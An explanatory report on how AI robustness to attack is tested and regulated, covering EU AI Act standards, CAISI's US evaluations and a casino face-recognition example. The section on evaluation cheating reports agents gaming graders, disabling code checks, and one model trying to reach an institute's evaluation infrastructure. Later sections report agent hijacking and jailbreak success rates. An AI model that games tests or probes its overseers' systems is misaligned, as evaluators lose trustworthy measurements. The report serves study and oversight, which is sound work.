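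A difficult test is only temporarily a good measure of robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from attacks in the 2025 Gray Swan competition. At first, those attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents tested. A developer could lower that rate by training on the benchmark, without necessarily making the agent harder to hijack in general.

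Training to a test can be useful if the test comes from real failures. OpenAI turned incidents from its internal use of a long-running agent into adversarial evaluations, and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the evaluations were based on faults that had already occurred in use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, likewise argue for integrating safety benchmarks with the settings where people use the models. They interviewed only five benchmark developers, so their work is better as a source of ideas than as a survey of the field.

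### Cheating on evaluations

Some agents get high scores by exploiting faults in the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, CAISI, November 2025) defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the test works. The definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule.

In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. CAISI searched its old records for both and found these cases:

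| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of runs solved this way (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

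In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was meant to send a request designed to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success.

CAISI used language models to search the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess an answer on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests offline, limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved sites, and states the rules more clearly. But stricter limits can deprive an agent of its normal tools, so it may look less capable than it would be in use.

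The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because when UK AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. The institute reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published capability results.

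These were capability tests, in which cheating makes a model look more capable. A faulty scorer can also make an agent look more robust than it is. If the scorer for the mailbox test checks only outgoing mail, it will miss an agent that obeys the stranger by sharing the whole invoice folder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, makes a similar point about flight bookings in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The final booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and an evaluator will notice the mistake only by examining all the steps.

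### Why crash tests worked

A test doesn't have to be realistic in every detail to be useful. In its crash tests, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars carrying dummies into walls, although real crashes involve people of all shapes hitting all sorts of things. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the agency that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012 as cars became safer. Crash tests account for only part of that number, since the period also brought seatbelt rules, enforceable standards and recalls of millions of vehicles.

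There is more direct evidence for the tests themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported that drivers of cars with its top rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest. Three conditions made this result possible.

A crash test result applies to cars on the road because a steel frame that absorbs an impact in a laboratory will absorb a similar impact on a road, even a year later, and the manufacturer sells thousands of nearly identical cars. Test results for AI products are less stable because the products change with every update, and a slightly different sentence can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Vendors could partly address this by freezing a version and retesting it after changes.

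A crash test has no attacker looking for the car's weakest point, but manufacturers do study the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute tested seven small sport utility vehicles that had its top rating for a crash at the front corner on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for that rating when the crash was on the passenger's side. The institute could fix this by testing both sides, but a tester of AI agents has no such short list of cases to cover, and attackers will look for whatever the test left out.

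Police and hospitals record injuries from real crashes, so researchers can check whether highly rated cars protect people better and can improve the tests when they don't. Weidinger and colleagues describe how European regulators widened the idea of a safe car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Drug regulators also learn from products in use. Reports of side effects helped reveal a heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines, and the authorities then adjusted their advice for males aged 12 to 17, the most affected group.

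AI testing only partly meets the first condition and can't meet the second. It could meet the third, but hardly any of the relevant data is public.

Even without that data, an imperfect test can justify rejecting a product. A border agency doesn't need fakes from all 50 states to turn down a document checker that accepts too many fakes from two of them. An imperfect test can also help a developer find and fix faults before release. But a buyer can't decide that a product is safe enough without knowing how test scores relate to what happens in use.

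### Checking scores against attacks in use

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether products with better robustness scores suffer fewer successful attacks once in use. The closest work concerns ordinary errors and misbehaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

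OpenAI has tested a more promising method, called deployment simulation. Its researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. They count how often the new replies contain each type of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at any data on its use.

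*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in the GPT-5.4 study, its simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after release. A test built from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, close to chance, so harder prompts don't necessarily give better forecasts. The simulation was hardest to apply to agents with tools, whose behaviour depends on files and services outside the conversation. It also replays past conversations, so it can't include attacks that nobody had tried when those conversations took place.

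A similar study of attacks would have to count attempts as well as successes. Suppose a popular agent faces 10,000 hijacking attempts in a month and 1% succeed, while a little-known rival faces 500 and 10% succeed. The popular agent has 100 incidents and the rival has 50, although the rival is ten times as easy to hijack. Vendors could estimate the number of attempts from their filters' logs, but the logs would miss undetected attacks. Investigators could search a random sample of ordinary sessions for these attacks, use the results to correct the success rates, and compare the corrected rates with each product's pre-release test scores.

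## Robustness standards in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness to attack a legal condition for selling "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or certain kinds of biometrics. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

The Act doesn't contain any tests. Five steps lead from the law to a tested product:

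1. The Act sets a general requirement.
2. European standards committees turn it into a harmonised standard, at the European Commission's request.
3. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, chooses a test method that satisfies the standard.
4. The provider, or in some cases an independent organisation called a notified body, assesses whether the system meets the requirement.
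5. National market surveillance authorities check systems already on sale and can order a provider to fix or withdraw one.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act uses "robustness" mainly for coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers resistance to attackers under "cybersecurity", in the article's fifth paragraph. A vendor who wants to know which attacks to test for should therefore start with the cybersecurity standard. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to connect the Act's legal terms with the language of machine learning research.

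Article 15(5) requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (roughly NIST's privacy attacks) and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but an instruction hidden in a CV to fool a recruitment system would presumably count as an adversarial example, which the Act describes as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

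Article 15 doesn't apply directly to either of the products used as examples so far. A road sign classifier in a bus comes under the EU's vehicle approval rules instead. An agent that only summarises a mailbox isn't high-risk, although other EU cybersecurity law may cover it. The same agent would be high-risk if it ranked job applications.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. This is a weak requirement, since the Commission has no deadline and providers don't have to use any methods that result.

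### How a standard gets legal force

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. A provider that does not follow the standard can still sell its system, but must show by other means that the system complies with the law.

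The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts in a joint committee, JTC 21. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't vote or write the text.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it will review the finished standards. It will use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Three of the criteria are especially hard for a test of robustness to attack to meet:

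- The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively.
- Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the provider's competence or resources.

A fixed list of attacks would satisfy all three criteria, but the test would be static. A skilled red team gives better evidence but less reproducible results, and the third criterion could make it harder to require providers to employ qualified attackers. The drafters could probably satisfy the checklist by standardising the attacker's access, budget and goals, and treating the testers' qualifications as part of the test method.

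### The draft on robustness

The draft European standard (prEN) on robustness has changed its number. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, shows that work began in May 2025 on prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, refers providers to that number, but prEN 18229-2 is now a draft on transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

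In July 2026, Luxembourg's government published Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list of the main standards. It includes parts of the 18229 series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. Accuracy and robustness became separate projects on 4 August 2026. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5 (EN 18229-5), and neither entry gives a reason for the split. The committee may have kept much of its earlier text, so the writing may have started before August.

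*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of its performance should stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand and where people use it. The Commission recognised in its request for standards that providers need a range of technical options to choose from according to the system's purpose. The planned standards are "horizontal", meaning that one text covers every sector, and at the time of the paper they didn't yet have that level of detail. The paper proposes several layers of standards, with general rules leading to more specific ones.

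This is a sensible proposal, but each layer would need its own committee and years of work. It would be better to begin with test methods for the few uses where attacks are most likely, such as biometrics, than with a complete set.

### The draft on cybersecurity

The draft on attacks is further along. CEN and CENELEC published prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), for comment in May. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional computer security to other standards.

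A provider who follows the draft first describes the system and its surroundings, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and selects measures against them. For data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the draft groups measures into the five kinds in Article 15: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A separate clause covers generative models, and the definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection, so the committee has gone beyond the attacks that the Act names.

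The testing chapter has sections on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-teaming. The headings under adversarial testing include choosing the relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker knows, which together make up most of a threat model. Another heading covers which events in a system's life trigger a test.

The draft mainly regulates how a provider chooses and justifies its tests. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the whole testing chapter takes up about four pages, and the section on acceptance criteria shares one of those pages with parts of four other sections. That is too little space to set an ε or a maximum attack success rate for each kind of high-risk system. The draft also has no normative references, meaning other standards that a user must apply, so it doesn't bring in a detailed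 method from the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

Two of the draft's principles give providers further latitude. The first lets a provider replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if it justifies this in the technical documentation. That is reasonable while defences are immature, but its effect will depend largely on whether anybody challenges the justifications. The second states, accurately, that following the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack.

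The committee's definition of an adversarial example, an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, needs work. It covers faint pixel changes but may not cover a silicone mask or a conspicuous sticker. The draft's definition of model evasion is wide enough to include these, so a careful provider would test them as well, but a less careful one could cite the narrower definition and test only pixel changes.

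### Why the standards are late

According to the standards catalogue iTeh, CEN and CENELEC put the draft standard prEN 18282 out for comment on 7 May 2026, instead of in August 2025 as planned, and plan to publish the final version in January 2027.

The Commission made its first request for standards in 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and replaced it in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, what each standard covered, and how the standards fitted together. The committee therefore had a lot to rewrite at about the time it had hoped to finish.

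Existing international standards didn't offer a quick solution. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, but rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses. The committee also seems to have been short of specialists. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that supports standards experts, published an open call for specialists in both subjects, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*. Another probable cause is that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the robustness of language models and agents either.

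The standards organisations have tried to speed up their work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that their technical board postponed new projects with no direct link to the Commission's request on 30 September 2025. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then a formal vote of the national members. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, the most important AI drafts could skip the vote if the enquiry went well. Skipping the vote saves time but removes the members' last chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry.

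By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published the standard on quality management, EN 18286. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft.

Legislators have also moved the deadline. When the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained the role of standards in 2024, the first high-risk systems had to comply from August 2026. In November 2025, ETUC reported, the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of support, including harmonised standards. The amended Act instead sets fixed dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

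The standards may still not be ready by December 2027. If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard on time, the Commission will have about ten months to review and cite it before then. The schedule for robustness is much tighter. The cybersecurity draft needs about eight months from the start of its enquiry, when it goes out for comment, to publication. At the same pace, the robustness enquiry would have to start by about April 2027 for the standard to be published by December, which would leave the Commission no time to review it.

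The Commission could write its own rules, known as common specifications, but in February 2026 it wasn't planning to. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

### A face recognition system at a casino

Suppose a company sells a system that compares the face of everyone entering a casino with photographs of banned gamblers. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people without their active involvement. It is high-risk, assuming that data protection law allows the casino to use it at all. (Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, like ID.me's face checks, isn't in this category.)

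The provider tests the system first. Under prEN 18282, it would have to consider at least three attackers: a banned gambler in disguise, a supplier who delivers a model with a backdoor, and someone who tampers with the training data. It would then choose which disguises to try, and that choice can decide the result. Protective face masks were among the easiest disguises to detect in NIST's 2023 blind test, so a provider that tried only those could report an excellent score.

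Under Article 43, a provider that has applied harmonised standards to its biometric system may assess the system itself or use a notified body. If the relevant standards don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Until the Commission cites a standard on robustness, the casino system will therefore probably need an outside assessment. Once the Commission cites a full set of standards, the provider can apply them and assess the system itself, even if they let it choose its own attacks and pass mark.

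For most other listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses itself in either case.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, including the test reports, and has access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, and as a last resort it can obtain the trained model with its parameters. It could then mount a white-box attack designed for the system and record the tests in Dioptra. But it doesn't have to attack the system if it finds the provider's tests convincing, so a system tested only against weak attacks could pass if the body's staff don't recognise from the reports that the attacks were weak.

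A notified body's certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. The provider must report changes to the system that could affect its compliance, but a new disguise that fools the system isn't such a change. The main protection against new disguises is the provider's duty to monitor the system after sale.

If the customer is a police force, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For biometric systems, this will usually be the data protection authority, which has expertise in privacy law but may have no experience testing classifiers by attacking them.

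The Act, as adopted in 2024, shares out the results unevenly:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Notified body | Test reports, data and, if necessary, the model |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data, and source code under stricter conditions |
| Casino | Instructions for use, including the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested |
| Public | An entry in an EU database with the certificate, declaration of conformity and instructions |

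The public can't see the database entries for police and border control systems. Even for the casino system, neither the casino nor a researcher has a right to see the test reports, so they may learn the system's stated level of robustness without learning which disguises the provider tested it against.

Market surveillance starts from complaints, reports of serious incidents or the authority's own checks. An authority can order corrections or a withdrawal, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a successful disguise is hard to detect afterwards. The Act requires systems like this one to log the images that led to a match. A banned gambler who fools the system produces no match, so the minimum log doesn't include the image. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), JTC 21's draft on logging,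 includes clauses on remote biometric identification. Keeping a small random sample of unmatched faces as well would help investigators, but data protection law discourages storing images of innocent visitors.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The most capable are classed as models "with systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model trained using more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are enforced by the Commission rather than national authorities.

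The adversarial testing in Article 55 is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a jailbreak that exposes such help clearly matters. An attack that hijacks a particular company's email agent matters less, unless the same weakness could cause large-scale harm. The company that builds the agent may add filters and tools that the model's provider never tested, and Article 55 doesn't apply to that company.

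No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models exists yet, and JTC 21 is working only on high-risk systems. Providers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. The code doesn't give the presumption of conformity that a cited standard would, but experts and companies finished it in 2025, when work on the robustness standard had barely begun.

### Measurement institutes and test facilities

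Several European countries have measurement institutes with experience with AI. The best known is France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), which is both the national metrology institute and a commercial test house. LNE evaluates AI systems for developers and public bodies. It also belongs to INESIA, the French government's institute for AI evaluation and security, along with the national cybersecurity agency and other public bodies.

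Unlike NIST with its face recognition tests, LNE sells certificates. Since 2021 it has offered a voluntary certificate for how companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. This can show that a company tests carefully, but not that a particular model withstands attack. LNE's subsidiary GMED is a notified body for medical devices, so the group has experience with assessments that have legal force. But a test house depends on paying customers and could lose some if it finds too many faults. Accreditation and state supervision reduce the risk that this makes it lenient, as would publishing how often applicants fail.

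The EU and its member states also fund testing and experimentation facilities for health, farming, manufacturing and cities. Developers use them to try nearly finished products in realistic conditions. A farming site can test a robot in a real field, for example, and a city site could test a camera against stickers on real signs at dusk. This is a good way to find out whether an attack on a model also works on the product. The facilities don't issue the certificates that the Act requires, and most of their work concerns ordinary performance.

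Market surveillance authorities will need similar help, because few of them could afford their own red team. The Act provides for EU testing support structures to give them independent technical advice.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

Since 1985, the EU has left technical details to standards organisations. Laws set "essential requirements", and committees work out how to meet them. The AI Act applies this method to questions that are partly about people's rights, and critics doubt that private committees should answer them.

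The casino system shows why technical and legal questions are hard to separate. Stricter software catches more disguises but also flags more genuine faces, and engineers can measure that trade-off. A committee that sets a threshold also decides how many innocent people a casino or police force may stop to catch one person in disguise, which is not an engineering question.

Supporters of delegation to standards bodies argue that members of parliament lack the expertise to write a useful rule about gradient steps, and that any such rule would be out of date within a few years. A committee can revise a standard without new legislation. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part in writing them. As safeguards, the Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object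 to one after citation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, says in its complaint to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replies that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, and the Commission has no official statistics. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and counting experts doesn't show who has time to write the drafts.

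Consumer and trade union groups have a presence in the committee. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of its working groups, and a small business association leads the group responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The EU pays the four official stakeholder organisations about €4.2 million a year in total, but that has to cover standards work in every field, from toys to telecommunications. The trade unions' share is only €366,000.

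A second complaint is about access. DIN sold the cybersecurity draft from €149.80 during an enquiry that closed on 15 July 2026, a trivial amount for a vendor but less so for a student or small charity that wants to follow several drafts. However, CEN (2025) reports that 31 of its 34 national members have online platforms for commenting on drafts. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as applying only after citation, when it is too late to influence the text.

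The committee's agendas, minutes and members' affiliations are even harder to obtain. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such a rule would exclude AI companies and the expertise they bring. That is a good argument against banning people with a conflict of interest, but not against naming their employers, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

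The European Ombudsman was also dissatisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important issues remained, particularly transparency, and asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards organisations.

More openness in the committee would help, but it wouldn't cover every important decision. If the final cybersecurity standard lets providers set their own acceptance criteria, the companies selling the systems will decide what level of protection is "appropriate". The drafters could limit this by requiring each provider to publish its threat model, its pass mark and the attack success rate it measured. A casino could then compare two products, and a researcher could point out an effective disguise that neither vendor had tested.

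## Voluntary government testing in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. CAISI tests American companies' models with their agreement and cannot require them to take part.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta wasn't among the five.

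The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. If CAISI finds, for example, that an unreleased model obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email, the developer can retrain it or add a filter before customers use it.

Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, which help CAISI measure dangerous capabilities because a refusal would hide what the model can do. These versions are less useful for testing robustness, which requires the version customers will get, with its filters on. CAISI used both kinds for a July 2026 report on a Chinese model. It measured the capabilities of three American models with their outer safeguards switched off, then ran its hijacking and jailbreak tests on American models in their public configuration.

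NIST's March briefing sorts CAISI's testing into general capability, national security (hacking, chemistry and biology), quick evaluations of Chinese models, and the security of agents. Only the last is entirely about robustness to attack, so CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May doesn't show how many tested robustness.

### Publication and consequences

In its public descriptions of the agreements, NIST promises confidential sharing of results and mentions no duty to publish them. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It runs the model on its own servers and chooses which results to publish. This partly explains why its detailed public reports are about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. The same reports include American models for comparison, so CAISI can evidently publish some named results for them too,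 at least after release.

A bad result has no automatic legal effect. Suppose CAISI hijacked an unreleased email agent in 60% of tasks. It could tell the developer and warn other agencies through the TRAINS task force. The developer could then fix the agent, delay it, or release it anyway.

Other parts of the government can act on what CAISI finds, so a company that volunteers for a test may face consequences it didn't agree to. Agencies can refuse to buy a model, and Congress can ban it from government devices. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece from August, cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case in which the administration judged a model unsafe for release.

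### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known report came out on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive comparison by a government agency of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran them on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

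Two of the findings concern robustness to attack, and for both of them NIST quotes R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models:

| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | On average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | The frontier models that CAISI evaluated |
| Jailbreaking, with one common technique | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests | 8% for the reference models |

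The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and stole login details, all in a simulation.

The hijacking figure is a ratio, so a buyer would also need the two rates it compares. Hijacking rates of 0.5% and 6% differ by a factor of 12, and so do 5% and 60%. In the first case, a company might reasonably use either model with some extra precautions, but in the second it should probably use neither to handle email. The American average can be at most about 8%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%.

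The jailbreak result is easier to interpret. The technique was already in common use, so anyone could copy it, and a model it works on 94% of the time is clearly vulnerable. The 8% figure may understate the risk, because the test was static and a jailbreak written for GPT-5 or Opus 4 might have worked much more often.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These must come from a slightly different count, since 94% is outside the first range, but the gap is very large on either count. The article also says that CAISI ran the models from local copies, which can be true only of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of GPT-5 or Opus 4. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to a model that a company downloads and runs itself.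 DeepSeek's online service might have had filters that would have blocked some of the attacks.

The hijacking result matters more to a company setting up a mailbox agent, since its own employees are unlikely to jailbreak the agent. The jailbreak result is more relevant to public safety, but it understates the problem, because someone who has downloaded a model can train it to stop refusing and won't need a jailbreak.

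DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced their models several times, so the 2025 figures are not a sound basis for choosing a product today.

### An examiner with a side

NIST's briefing lists five areas of focus for CAISI, including shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" and tracking competition with China. These aims give CAISI an interest in finding foreign models worse than American ones.

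Presenting the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. A test of three models from one company can't support a claim that broad. Alongside the security results, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, a separate issue from whether an attacker can hijack them. Axios soon quoted Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

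The American baseline was also incomplete, because all four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hansen's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini were missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result per attempt in the 2026 hijacking competition, and CAISI's summary stresses how sharply frontier models differed. "American" and "Chinese" are therefore poor categories for a buyer, who has to choose a particular model.

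None of this shows that the DeepSeek measurements were wrong. A bias would have to be very crude to produce results of 94% and 8% from similar models, and other researchers could expose it by repeating the jailbreak test, since DeepSeek's weights are public. Testing DeepSeek's most secure model also favored DeepSeek.

CAISI's later reports are better evidence of its fairness, because some of their findings are unfavorable to American AI, which the office promotes. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

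The same evaluation placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. A sceptic could suspect CAISI of picking the harder benchmarks. CAISI says that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. It also included some unpublished tests, which outsiders can't check. (The V4 Pro evaluation covered capability and cost, not robustness.)

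### The report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most informative report for robustness. The model is open-weight, comes from a company in Beijing, and had fairly good hijacking results.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated office with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. The attacker hides instructions for one of four malicious tasks in one of these three sources, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best against the model, as a real attacker probably would, and then tested it on a separate set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

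CAISI then used an evolutionary search program to write new attacks for each model. The program generates candidate attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. CAISI recorded how the success rate of the best attack rose with the number of candidates tested. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

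This second test measures the resources an attacker needs, which a single success rate does not capture. But the test is narrow. CAISI ran it on only one of the 12 combinations, five times per model. CAISI is suitably cautious in saying that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known software flaw, where the prompts stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The 30 hacking requests are a small sample, and a model that refused all of them could still have a true compliance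 rate of nearly 10%.

CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters, because a company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself gets no filters with it. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between those two setups, but it doesn't show which underlying model is more robust. A company that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 might get a different result.

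Both reports suggest that CAISI's technical staff measure carefully and report results that don't support the government's position. Bias is more likely in the choice of what to publish. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models where appropriate, while the agreements provide for confidential sharing of results on American ones. An institute could measure every model honestly and still mislead buyers by publishing only some of the results. However, CAISI did publish poor results for a named American model, one of Anthropic's, in its hijacking experiment of January 2025.

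### CAISI in 2026

The centre published guidance at the start of the year. In April its new director, Collin Burns, left after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

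In early May, as CAISI announced the new agreements, reports appeared that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software, had prompted the idea. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a process for identifying frontier models and a voluntary programme in which companies give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

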